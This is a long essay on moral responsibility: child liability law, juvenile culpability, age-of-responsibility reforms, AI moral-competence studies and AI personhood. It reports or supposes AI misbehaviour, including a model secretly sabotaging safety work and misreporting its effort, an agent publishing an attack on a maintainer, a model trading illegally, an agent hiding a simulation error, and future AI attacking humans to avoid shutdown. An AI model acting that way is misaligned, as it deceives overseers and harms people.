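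Suppose that Jonas, who is six, has inherited €2 million from his grandmother. He throws a stone that blinds another child in one eye. He is too young to be responsible, and his parents were supervising him properly, so they owe nothing. A court could still order him to pay, under a rule that German lawyers call the "millionaires' paragraph". If Jonas had almost no money, the other child would get nothing from him, even though he would have thrown the same stone and understood just as little about it.

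According to Fischer, this is the only rule in the Code that bases liability on fairness alone. It was a compromise, since the commission that wrote the first draft wanted no liability of this kind, while the second commission favoured a rule that might have covered a great deal of faultless harm. Courts have also limited the rule by asking whether a sensible adult who did the same thing in the same situation would have been at fault. If nobody could have known there was a child behind the hedge, Jonas need not pay, because he should not be worse off than an adult.

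Section 829 applies only to people who lack the understanding or control that responsibility normally requires, and it makes them bear the consequences only if they can pay. Jonas's money matters to how the loss is shared, because it is a reason for him, rather than the injured child's family, to meet the cost. But nobody thinks it makes him a better candidate for blame than he would be if he had only pocket money, so the ability to pay is not part of what makes someone fit for moral responsibility.

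### Children who cannot vote

If children are less responsible because they understand less or have less control, the usual explanation for treating young offenders leniently is easy to state. Brink (2019), in *The Moral Asymmetry of Juvenile and Adult Offenders*, uses a simple formula:

P ∝ D = W × R

Punishment should be in proportion to what the offender deserves, which is the seriousness of the wrong multiplied by how responsible the offender was. Suppose a robbery has a seriousness of 10. An adult with full responsibility, counted as 1, deserves 10. A 15-year-old whose limited self-control and experience reduce his responsibility to 0.6 deserves 6. Nobody can measure these quantities so exactly, but the formula shows how a boy can do something just as wrong as a man does and deserve less punishment for it.

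Gideon Yaffe, a philosopher at Yale, thinks this is the wrong explanation. He begins *The Age of Culpability* with Christopher Simmons, who at 17 picked a woman at random, took her from her bedroom, tied her up and threw her off a bridge. In 2005 the Supreme Court used his case to abolish the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Yaffe agrees that Simmons deserved more leniency than an 18-year-old who did the same thing, but not because he was less mature.

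One difficulty with basing leniency on maturity is that maturity varies among children. According to The Irish Times' *Would lowering voting age justify being tougher on under 18s?*, some offenders under 18 are well aware that they are doing wrong, which suggests that only some children should get leniency. Yaffe wants to explain why all children should get it. He also points out that if age is just a rough guide to maturity, we should welcome a better one. If girls mature sooner than boys, perhaps girls should lose their protection at 16 and boys at 18, but he expects most people to recoil from that. He even thinks we would still be lenient to children if scientists discovered that they were as mature as adults.

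His own explanation is political, and runs roughly as follows:

1. How culpable someone is for a crime depends partly on how strong his legal reasons were for not committing it.
2. People who have less say over the law have weaker legal reasons to obey it.
3. Children have less say over the law, mainly because they cannot vote.
4. So a child is less culpable than an adult for the same crime.

Brink compares the underlying thought with the American colonists' complaint about taxation, and calls the children's version "incarceration without representation".

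The obvious reply to Yaffe's argument is that there must be some reason why children can't vote. Morse says the reason is that they are, on average, less rational and less experienced than adults, and he reports that virtually everyone who hears the argument says the same. Brink likewise holds that the political explanation depends on something like the developmental one. If they are right, explaining children's responsibility by their lack of a vote still depends on what they understand and how well they control themselves.

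Yaffe could answer that it doesn't matter why children have no say, as long as they have none. British women had no vote in national elections before 1918, for no good reason. Suffragettes who broke shop windows argued that they owed little to laws they had no part in making, and many people would now have some sympathy with that. But a woman who poisoned her husband in 1900 does not seem any less culpable because she couldn't vote. Yaffe's argument is more persuasive for crimes that defy the government's authority than for crimes that would be dreadful even without a government, such as the murder Simmons committed. Yaffe also needs a further reason to treat a child differently from a foreign tourist, who can't vote either but is punished no less for burglary.

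Morse doesn't share the intuition that children should get leniency even if they turned out to be as mature as adults, and only one student in a seminar he taught did. He would prefer courts to judge each young person's responsibility individually, at least for serious crimes. He adds that mature teenagers who get leniency they don't deserve usually still receive a substantial punishment, so the mistake may not be very serious.

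Whoever is right about the criminal law, Yaffe's explanation does not apply to ordinary blame. The neighbour's right not to have stones thrown through her window doesn't depend on parliament, so the boy's inability to vote doesn't weaken his reasons to respect it. If she should be lenient with him, it must be because of what he is like.

### Where countries draw the line

Judging each child individually is difficult. In RP's case, the court had to decide what had been in his mind at eleven from reports made when he was nearly an adult. A fixed age avoids this difficulty but is wrong for some children above and below it. Parliaments can also change a fixed age easily, and several have done so recently for reasons that had little to do with what children understand.

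Sweden had kept its age of criminal responsibility at 15 since 1864. The government wanted to lower it to 13 but dropped the plan, as Reuters' *Sweden drops plan to lower age of criminal responsibility to 13 years* (2026) reported in June. On 13 August 2026 parliament voted 281 to 66 to lower the age to 14 for serious crimes only, according to NRK's *SVT* (2026), which lists murder, aggravated rape and serious weapons offences among the crimes for which a 14-year-old can now go to prison. The change took effect on 10 September and will last for five years, according to Riksdagen's *Skärpta regler för unga lagöverträdare* (2026). Parliament also reduced the sentencing discount for offenders under 18 and abolished it for young adults.

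The government cited a large increase in serious crime among the young and the need to keep the justice system credible. Gunnar Strömmer, the justice minister, said the old system failed to protect the public, give victims redress or break the destructive patterns around these children. In the debate, Teresa Carvalho of the Social Democrats, who voted for the change, said she didn't think anyone wanted 14-year-olds in prison. But gangs were increasingly using children to carry out murders and bombings, and she said the number of under-15s involved in murder cases had risen by more than 700 per cent since 2022.

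None of these reasons is that Swedish 14-year-olds understand more than they used to. Vallentin (2026) reports in *Historisk ændring* that it was organisations and opposition politicians who appealed to understanding, criticising the change because they did not believe that 14-year-olds can understand the consequences of their actions.

The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different questions. If gangs recruit children because courts can't punish them, punishing 14-year-olds may make that age group less useful to gangs, although the gangs could recruit 13-year-olds instead. This argument is about deterrence, and it could be sound even if a 14-year-old were no more to blame than a 10-year-old. But then the state would be imprisoning him largely to influence the adults who sent him, and it would owe him a better explanation than the system's need to be credible.

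Another problem with lowering the age only for serious crimes is that a boy doesn't become more mature by doing something worse. In Brink's formula, the seriousness of a murder already increases the punishment through W, and it doesn't increase R. Brink makes a related complaint about American laws that send ever younger children to adult courts because of how serious their crimes are. In 2000, for example, California made adult trials compulsory for anyone of 14 or over accused of murder or certain sexual offences.

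There is, however, a decent argument for a lower age for murder. If children understand some wrongs before others, as the High Court of Australia thought, a 14-year-old is likely to see what is wrong with killing someone well before he sees what is wrong with forging a receipt. The argument is weaker for weapons offences, since a boy who looks after a gun for an older cousin may have only a hazy idea of the harm he is helping to do. It also leaves out self-control and resistance to pressure, where 14-year-olds are furthest behind adults, a weakness gangs are well placed to exploit.

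Australian jurisdictions have both raised and lowered the age of criminal responsibility. In 2023 Bar News reported that Victoria planned to raise its age to 12, and the state's parliament passed the change in 2024. The Australian Capital Territory raised its age to 14 in July 2025, with exceptions for children of 12 and 13 accused of a few very serious crimes. Supporters of raising the age cited research into child development and evidence that early contact with the courts makes later offending more likely.

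The Northern Territory raised its age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 12 in August 2023. A new government came to power the following year after promising to be tougher on crime, and it had lowered the age back to 10 by the end of October 2024. It argued that courts would now be able to send children to programmes that dealt with the causes of their behaviour. That may be a good reason to intervene in a ten-year-old's life, but a court doesn't need to find the child guilty of anything to do so.

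## What AI systems in 2026 have of each condition

A child's age gives a court a rough idea of what he understands, but an AI system's age is no such guide, because within months of its creation it may write a better essay about promises than most adults can. The systems discussed here are large language models, programs trained first to predict text, using vast amounts of writing, and then to give answers people approve of. Many now work as agents, meaning someone has connected them to tools so that they can send messages or change files without a person choosing each step.

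A good essay is weak evidence of understanding, because a model could have learned the right phrases without understanding their point. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that make them right. Researchers have tried several ways of telling the two apart, but most tested models that have since been surpassed. Their results are therefore better evidence of which abilities a model can have without others than of how good the newest systems are.

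### Models and moral philosophers

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave short stories to six models and members of the public, and in a second experiment also to professional philosophers. Each had to identify the morally important features of a story, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would help to know. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

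The first experiment used twelve published dilemmas, and no model did significantly worse than the public at anything. The second used twelve new stories in which the important details lay among trivial ones. This time three of the six models were worse than the public at picking out what mattered. The researchers turned the comparisons into a score, β, for each model, with the public at 0. The chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the public's is then:

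e^β ÷ (1 + e^β)

GPT-4o scored 0.33 in the first experiment, which gives it a 58 per cent chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 in the second, which gives it 41 per cent, a modest deficit, especially as the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each story. The philosophers did no better than the public, so either their training didn't help or the judges couldn't tell that it had.

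The difference between the experiments matters because the wording of a published dilemma shows the reader what is important, as when a story says that a man "broke his promise" to an "elderly neighbour". The man who stayed in to watch the football had no such description to guide him, and neither does an AI agent working through somebody's emails.

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since defended a more optimistic view. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes. Leading models' essays had earned only about 60 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair because nobody had marked the philosophers' essays, so they asked the models to write marking schemes too. The schemes by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar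 also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the collection's own rules allowed. Rewriting those criteria raised the average mark for the models' essays from 71 to 89 per cent.

A very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, also covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, although its essays earned only 54. The exercise may therefore mostly test whether a model can produce the sort of points people raise when they discuss a dilemma. The philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of theirs, but the largest group of points the philosophers missed was general advice, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. AI systems also did most of the marking and rewriting. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models make their judgments for the right reasons.

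Even so, it is now hard to deny that models can do, in writing, much of what Hills requires for moral understanding. They can explain why an act is wrong and supply a reason when given only the verdict. By contrast, Eleanor, who knew only what Mary had told her about eating meat, could not have written a marking scheme for a question about eating fish.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

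The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six ascending stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. About half of adults reason at the fourth stage, which concerns rules and social order. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues put six well-known dilemmas to 13 models and had another model assign each answer to a stage. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the answers, compared with about 20 per cent for human adults.

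Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers, and call this "moral ventriloquism". Their best evidence is that some models gave reasons from one stage but made choices that fitted another. In one dilemma, a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife. Such a model might write movingly about the value of human life and then advise him not to steal because it is against the law. In most models the reasons and choices broadly agreed, and the largest mismatches were in three medium-sized models.

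Models reasoned at much the same stage about every dilemma, but this is less worrying, since a moral philosopher might do so too. Even when a model's reason agrees with its choice, the reason may not have produced the choice. To test whether it did, an experimenter has to change something and observe the effect. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with questions that were mostly not about morality. They arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Models began to choose (A) more often, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern.

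People also explain their actions with reasons that didn't motivate them. Sliwa's Julie acts well and can hardly explain herself, yet she seems to understand morality. An unreliable explanation therefore doesn't prove a lack of understanding, but it does damage answerability. A model asked why it did something hasn't really answered if its reply would have been much the same whatever the cause.

### The same case in different words

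If moral considerations decide what a model concludes, its conclusion shouldn't change when only the wording does. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models were given the same post again. Retelling the story in a different voice, for example in the third person, changed 24.3 per cent.

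Some of those changes may be defensible, because the way a man describes his own quarrel can be evidence of what he is like, and a neutral retelling removes that evidence. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. When the researchers kept the quarrel the same but asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the two versions produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time.

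Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for a different kind of consistency. They showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as a cruel act and a disloyal one, and asked which was worse. A model that rates cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, should also rate cruelty worse than disloyalty. If it doesn't, no ranking of the three can explain its choices. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, which also showed how strongly it favored one over the other.

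Each model faced 12 sets of choices, 60 in all. In 36 sets, the answers to which the model gave the higher probability all fitted a single ranking of the wrongs. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, in which the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 90 per cent in every choice. Swapping the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases.

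When the researchers averaged each model's answers, however, four of the five appeared to have a tidy ranking, with physical harm at the top. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Cruelty worse than cheating | Cheating worse than disloyalty | Cruelty worse than disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Order swapped | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

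The rankings in each of the first two rows are circular. In the first row, cruelty is worse than cheating, cheating is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than cruelty. The second row reverses each comparison. Yet the averages suggest a model that always ranks cruelty as worst and disloyalty as least bad. A study that reports only averages could easily credit a model with values that don't guide any of its choices.

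The models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, so the test measured something like their first reactions. Ranking competing principles is also part of ethical sophistication, which fitness for responsibility doesn't require. A person can understand why he should not have broken a promise to his neighbour without having a settled view on whether disloyalty is worse than cheating. But he would be in a worse position if his view of the broken promise depended on which of two options he read first.

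### From judgment to conduct

A model that gives excellent advice may still behave badly when it has to act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, the model had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The others concerned a chemical leak and a bank customer's question about personal data. The researchers wrote each situation in five ways, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times.

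With the stakes held fixed, rewording the prompt changed how often one model took a given action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. But the models also responded to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96 per cent of runs when the plan added an insignificant fee, and in 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. That looks very much like responding to a moral reason.

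The same model did worse with the bank customer. It favoured openness so strongly that it kept giving him details from internal documents after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and he had said he would rather read the policy online. Openness usually matters because it helps the person asking. Here it did not help him, but the model seems to have followed the rule anyway.

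Brink's standard for responsibility requires an agent to regularly recognise reasons and act on them. On this evidence, models do so fairly regularly, but their conduct also depends on things that are not reasons. In a separate test of illegal share dealing, Libert and colleagues varied only the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 per cent of runs at the lowest setting and 53.3 per cent at a higher one. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every setting.

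How a model learns may affect whether its good judgment carries over into conduct. A model trained on cases very like those in a test of its behaviour might pass the test but behave no better anywhere else, like a child who has learned only not to throw stones at one particular window. If another model practised advising people on ethical dilemmas and then behaved better in very different situations, it would have learned something more general. That could be an understanding of the reasons, or just a broad habit of sounding and acting considerate.

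Moral judgment could even make a model's conduct worse. For example, a company might ask a model to help teach other models to evade monitoring as part of a safety experiment. If the model has ethical doubts about the work, it might abandon solutions that would have succeeded and report that it did its best.

An open refusal might have been reasonable. A clerk who thinks an order is wrong can refuse to carry it out, and people may admire him for it. If he pretends to obey and secretly discards the paperwork, his doubts may be just as sound, but he has deceived everyone who relied on him. The imagined model would likewise be responding to a moral consideration, and that would make its conduct less trustworthy.

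Bad conduct of this kind would not prove that a model was unfit for responsibility, since fully responsible adults also deceive their employers, and we blame them for it. The effect of rewording on a model's conduct is stronger evidence. A man who lets his neighbour down to watch football has at least weighed her against something he wanted. If a model sells the expensive plan only because of how a sentence was phrased, it is hard to find anything in the decision to blame.

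### Free will and the capacity for remorse

Blame also requires control over one's actions, which was assumed in the comparison of the four cases. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that a machine could have as much control as free will requires. On his account, the system must act on goals and beliefs, it must have more than one course of action open to it, and its goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does.

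To find out whether a system meets them, List would ask whether treating it as an agent that makes choices best explains its behaviour. A thermostat fails, because a simple mechanical explanation is just as good. A complex AI system may pass, because nobody could explain its decisions by listing electrical events. List thinks what counts is whether several options are open at the level at which we talk about choices. A system could pass even though each electrical event fixes the next one, which he thinks could also be true of the cells in a human brain. He does not claim that any present system has free will.

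List's third condition requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and that it would have acted the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances. The rewording experiments suggest that some models have trouble with the second requirement. If a model protects the elderly customer in one version of the story and not in another, concern for the customer did not determine what it did. Even if the new wording gave the model a new goal, goals that change with the phrasing don't explain much. List mentions the related worry that a model's inconsistent answers may show that it has no stable beliefs.

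Moral responsibility requires moral cognition, the ability to think in moral terms, as well as free will in this sense. List thinks that great apes probably have this kind of free will, but people do not hold them morally responsible for what they do. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that current models cannot reason morally because they do not work out for themselves which principles to follow. This test seems demanding, since most people got their principles from their parents. But Lu is asking whether an AI system could have an ethics of its own, and leaves open what responsibility would require.

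Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, takes a much stronger position. He imagines Adam, who has to decide whether doctors should keep trying to save his comatose father or let him die so that his organs can save three other people. Adam types the details into an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would say, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow and foolish, although using an app to calculate a mortgage would be sensible. The decision about his father and any remorse that follows are Adam's own, whereas anyone could calculate the mortgage for him.

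According to Sparrow, no decision belongs to a machine in this way, because neither guilt nor forgiveness could transform its life. He also thinks that we recognise remorse in people's faces and voices, and that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether it felt any. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and that only the people who design and use them do ethics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the milder point that moral decisions affect the lives of the people who make them in a way that they would not affect a hypothetical "moral" model.

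The story about Adam shows that he can't hand over his responsibility to an app, but not that an agent with no life that could be ruined would fail to understand what was at stake for his father. Sparrow's claim about remorse is about living with what one has done, and a person may be responsible without ever doing that. The claim might still explain why we would rather not leave such decisions to a machine, however well it had judged other cases.

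### What a sanction could take away

People can switch off a misbehaving model, limit its tools or delete it, but a sanction in the relevant sense has to take something from the agent because of what it did. A deployed model ordinarily has no money to pay a fine, no job it wants to keep and no legal rights to lose, although some people have proposed giving AI systems assets or legal standing.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify conditions under which nobody can be held to account for what an AI system does. One is that the system cannot legally be sued, fined or imprisoned. The paper also examines an incident involving an agent built with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. After a volunteer who helped maintain a popular piece of software rejected a change the agent had submitted,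 the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had an invented human identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Roughly a quarter of the online comments the volunteer saw took the agent's side.

He could be angry with the agent, but he could do very little to it. Even its reputation was attached to an invented name, which whoever ran it could have changed.

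Copying makes the problem worse because it raises the question of which copy to punish, which doesn't arise with a human offender. Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of one model to answer letters, and one of them libels a customer. Shutting down that copy would only end a task that was about to finish anyway. Deleting the model would also remove the 999 copies that had libelled nobody, and if its developer had published the files, other people would still be running it.

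### Suffering, remembering and repairing

Nguyen and colleagues assume that AI systems have no subjective experience and never will. Many people agree, but the study's interviews could not establish this. There is no accepted test for suffering in a machine. What a model says about its feelings is poor evidence, because it learned to talk about pain from people who had felt it, and later training affects how it describes itself. Neither begging not to be switched off nor calmly denying that it has feelings shows whether it suffers. Nobody has good evidence that a sanction would hurt a present-day model, or proof that it couldn't.

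An ordinary conversation does not change a model's internal settings, so the model has no memory of it in the next conversation unless someone stores notes or a transcript and supplies them. Many products keep such records, and a model that receives them may well be able to describe what it did earlier. It is then in much the same position as the driver who woke in hospital with no memory of her crash. It has a reliable report that it caused some harm and can draw conclusions from it, but the people who keep the records decide whether the model will see them again.

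It is also unclear whose past the records describe. A company may replace the model behind a product overnight, and the new model will read the old one's notes as its own. It might then apologise for something a different model did. A human who apologised for someone else's act as if it were their own would be confused or lying, but here there may be no settled fact about who ought to be sorry.

Agents do better within a single task. An agent that has just deleted the wrong folder can often work out that it did so and adjust its next step. If responsibility requires only that an agent can see, when it decides, that what follows will be its own doing, some agents may already meet that requirement while the task lasts. They would not need to remember the act a week later, just as the woman with amnesia did not need to remember insulting her sister.

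Current systems are best at repair. An agent can restore the folder from a backup, correct a false statement or write to everyone who received it. The OpenClaw agent could presumably have taken down its attack and published a correction, which would have helped the volunteer whether or not the agent felt remorse. But an agent can repair only what its tools let it reach, and when repair requires money, someone else has to pay.

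### Why retraining is not holding to account

When a model does harm, its developer will often retrain it. Retraining can improve the model's behaviour without leading it to reconsider its moral outlook. Lu gives the example of a military drone that gets better at sparing medics in simulated combat because it has adjusted to a system of points. Retraining can still look like punishment, since something unwelcome follows a bad act and the behaviour improves, and in some kinds of training engineers speak of rewards and penalties.

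In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes how an agent is held to account. Someone with the standing to do so asks the agent to explain itself, the two sides discuss the explanation, and a judgment follows, with a sanction if necessary. Updating the AI system is a separate, final step. Kun thinks this is the purpose of the process, because people need protection from future harm, but he also allows an update to follow directly from a request for information or a discussion, without a sanction. In his examples, the party held to account is usually a developer or a company.

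Retraining responds to a model's tendency to cause harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. Suppose engineers discover during testing that a model tends to delete patients' appointments, and retrain it before any clinic uses it. They would make the same change if it had already deleted 500 appointments, because the harm would matter only as a sign of the tendency. A sanction responds to something the agent did, so there would be nothing to sanction if the problem were caught in testing.

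Retraining also doesn't require the model to explain itself, accept that it was wrong or put anything right, and afterwards the model may not in any sense know that it has changed. One expert whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed thought that punishing a machine was probably pointless if nobody could rehabilitate it. Engineers can change a model's behaviour far more thoroughly than a prison can change an offender's, but they can't yet show that the model has come to see its earlier act as a wrong that it committed. Retraining would be closer to holding the model to account if it began with the act, put the complaint to the model and depended on its reply, though it would still not take anything from the model.

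A model can be good at foreseeing consequences without bearing them, just as a weather forecaster can predict a flood in a town where he doesn't live. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent running a scientific simulation. It may predict correctly that relaxing a setting will hide an error, and relax it anyway because its task is to get the simulation to finish. Predicting the result doesn't give the agent a future of its own to protect. Foresight is still worth having, since Weber's responsible politician needs it too, but it is part of understanding what one is doing rather than of bearing the consequences.

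### How AI systems differ from a child

AI systems can seem like children because, like the boy who broke the window, they fall short of both conditions. The table compares the two. Its last column distinguishes what researchers have tested, what follows from how people set these systems up, and what is still disputed.

| | Boy of five | Typical AI system in 2026 | Basis for the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
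| Explains why an act is wrong | In a few words | At length, with most of the points philosophers raise | Measured |
| Acts on moral reasons | Sometimes | Often, but rewording can change what it does | Measured, mostly in simulations |
| Understands those reasons | Partly | Unclear | Disputed |
| Has something a sanction can take | Pocket money, freedom to play outside | Ordinarily nothing of its own | Follows from how people deploy it |
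| Suffers from a sanction | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
| Remembers the act later | Yes, if imperfectly | Only through records that others keep | Follows from how people deploy it |
| Lives with having done it | Beginning to | Unclear | Disputed |
| Repairs the harm | With his parents' help | Can undo some of it, but cannot pay | Follows from how people deploy it |

The boy's abilities also develop in a different order from a model's. He may cry at the sight of his neighbour's cut hand long before he can explain what he owes her, and his parents will rightly take his tears as a sign that he has begun to understand. A model gives the explanation first, and people must then look for evidence of any understanding or feeling behind the explanation. The High Court of Australia refused to infer what RP understood from what he had done, and wanted evidence about his schooling and his home. Inferring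 what a model understands from how well it writes would be at least as rash.

His parents can also expect the missing parts to develop more or less together by the time he is grown up. People can't expect the same of AI. Better training might make a model behave as steadily as a conscientious adult but leave it just as unable to pay for a window. Whether it ever has money or a lasting memory depends mostly on what people decide to give it, and they can't tell from training scores or good behaviour whether it could ever suffer.

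## What the two conditions mean for living with created intelligences

A child grows up whether or not his parents think he is ready, but people will have to decide how much independence to give an AI system. Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about people who face this decision. They own digients, animated creatures that live in virtual worlds and learn from experience, as children do. The company Blue Gamma sells digients as pets and later goes out of business. Most owners lose interest, but a few spend years raising theirs. These owners include Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper with a digient called Jax, and Derek Brooks, who has two called Marco and Polo.

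Marco and Polo beg strangers for money. They use Derek's account, so they know the strangers will refuse and complain to him, and Marco wants Derek to see what is wrong with that arrangement. He has heard about Voyl, a digient whose owner, a lawyer named Gerald Hecht, has turned him into a corporation. Voyl has his own account, owns property and pays taxes, and people can sue him. Marco wants the same, and Derek tells him he isn't old enough.

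Later the digients' virtual world becomes almost deserted, and their owners can't afford to move them to a new one. Binary Desire, which makes sex dolls, offers to pay for the move in return for rights to copies of the digients. It would alter the copies' desires to make them love its customers. Marco is willing. When Derek tells him he still isn't ready to be a corporation, Marco asks, "Ready mean always agree with you?" Derek admits that it doesn't. To have real autonomy, Marco must be free to do things that Derek thinks are mistakes.

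The characters have different ideas of what would make a digient ready. Hecht starts with consequences, giving Voyl property and legal liability while still teaching him business law. Marco relies on his understanding, explaining that editing his own desires would be dangerous because he might make a mistake that stopped him from correcting it. Derek is impressed, but remembers from college that being good at arguing isn't the same as being mature. Ana wants experience, and would respect Jax's decision to accept such an offer only if he had already had a job and a romantic relationship, because the results could be permanent. She seems to think people come to understand serious consequences by living with smaller ones.

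Derek notices that the digients can't get the experience Ana's standard requires while their owners shelter them. In the end he accepts the offer. He thinks Marco may understand his own nature better than Derek does, but he also wants to save Ana from a job that would require her to wear a mood-altering patch. Nobody independent checks whether he is deciding for Marco's sake.

Being ready to run one's own life is not quite the same as being fit for moral responsibility. A 14-year-old girl may be to blame for stealing a bicycle and still be too young to take out a mortgage. Marco could be to blame for his prank with Derek's account, since he knew what he was doing to Derek, even if he was not ready to sign away a copy of himself forever.

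### Leaving every consequence with humans

Ana also tries to interest Exponential Appliances in the digients. The company's representatives enjoy meeting them but turn her down because the digients have come to think of themselves as persons, and Exponential wants superintelligent products rather than superintelligent employees. Ana concludes that the company wants something that responds like a person but isn't owed the same obligations as a person.

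AI companies now sell their systems on roughly those terms. Suppose Helen, a farmer, uses an AI agent to control her irrigation. It opens a sluice to save her potatoes and floods her neighbour Ravi's barn, which costs him £40,000 to repair. If the law treats the agent as a tool, Ravi can claim from Helen or, if the agent was defective, from its developer. Nobody sues the agent, and Helen can switch it off as she would a pump.

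Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (November 2026) favours this kind of arrangement, in which AI has no standing of its own. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, that Utah followed in 2024, and that legislators seemed to think personhood for anything but human beings would dilute human rights. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, is less categorical. He explains that legal systems have extended personhood to non-human entities either because it is useful, as with companies, or because of their moral worth. He thinks neither reason is yet strong enough for AI.

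This arrangement demands a lot of owners and developers. Helen may have to pay for the barn even if she chose a good agent and set it up carefully. Honoré would say that because she profits when the agent saves her crop, she should bear the loss when it floods her neighbour. She can insure against that loss, as she presumably does for her tractor.

It is harder to see who should pay for the harm an AI agent does if the agent has no living owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest that the law could make some AI agents answerable in the way maritime law makes ships answerable. When a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or hard to identify, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victim.

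The comparison between ownerless agents and ships supports less than its proponents suggest. Arresting a ship works because the ship is worth money, and nobody has to believe that it could have behaved better. A court could likewise seize an ownerless agent's money and shut the agent down while treating it as lost property.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) raises a better objection, which applies even when the owner is easy to find. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. The company might have been unable to predict the murders, whereas the employee could have chosen not to commit them. Similarly, Helen can't check every decision her agent makes without losing the benefit of having an agent. A sanction that influenced the agent directly might prevent harm that she could not.

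### Giving AI systems something to lose

Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could have a duty to pay damages without having a vote, and without anyone first deciding whether it was conscious. They borrow from Roman law, which let a slave owner give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to trade with. If the business failed, the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance from which an agent's victims could claim. If Helen's agent had £25,000, Ravi would get that, but he would need some other rule to recover the remaining £15,000. The precedent is uncomfortable because the slave was a person whom the arrangement wronged.

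A fund can compensate Ravi without having any effect on the agent. To influence its behaviour, the loss of the money has to matter to what it is trying to do. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which is meant to achieve this. It would work as follows:

1. Human owners register the company and give one AI system its master key, a secret code that proves an instruction comes from the company.
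2. The managing system issues limited keys to other AI systems. One might be able to inspect a network but not change it, while another could spend up to $100.
3. Banks and suppliers check these keys. Anything an AI system does with a valid key counts as the company's act.
4. If the company does harm, the victim sues it, and a court can take its assets.

An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. A manager that breaks the law, or gives a powerful key to a system with different goals, risks losing both. Badly managed companies would go bankrupt, so Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent aims. Courts would then not have to decide whether 17 copies of a model are one agent or 17.

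They illustrate why that question matters with twin sisters, Anna and Betty. If Betty commits a crime and cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter her. But if each sister is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. A court would have to punish both sisters to deter them.

According to Arbel and colleagues, an A-corp would generally obey the law even if none of the AI systems running it cared about lawfulness. That may make it safer, but it would obey for the same reason that Victor the swindler would have left the widow alone if he had feared the police. Such a company could bear consequences without being fit for blame. Ravi might be satisfied with compensation, but he would probably object if he learned that the company had worked out what his barn was worth and decided that flooding it was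 worth the cost.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AI systems to have property in order to prevent a war between them and humanity. They are writing about future systems that can do most economically valuable work better than people and that pursue goals nobody intended. Under present law, they argue, such a system would expect its owner to switch it off or reprogram it, so the threat of a further penalty would hardly deter it. Both the system and the humans who feared it would have a reason to attack first.

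Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are invented, and the humans' score comes first in each pair:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
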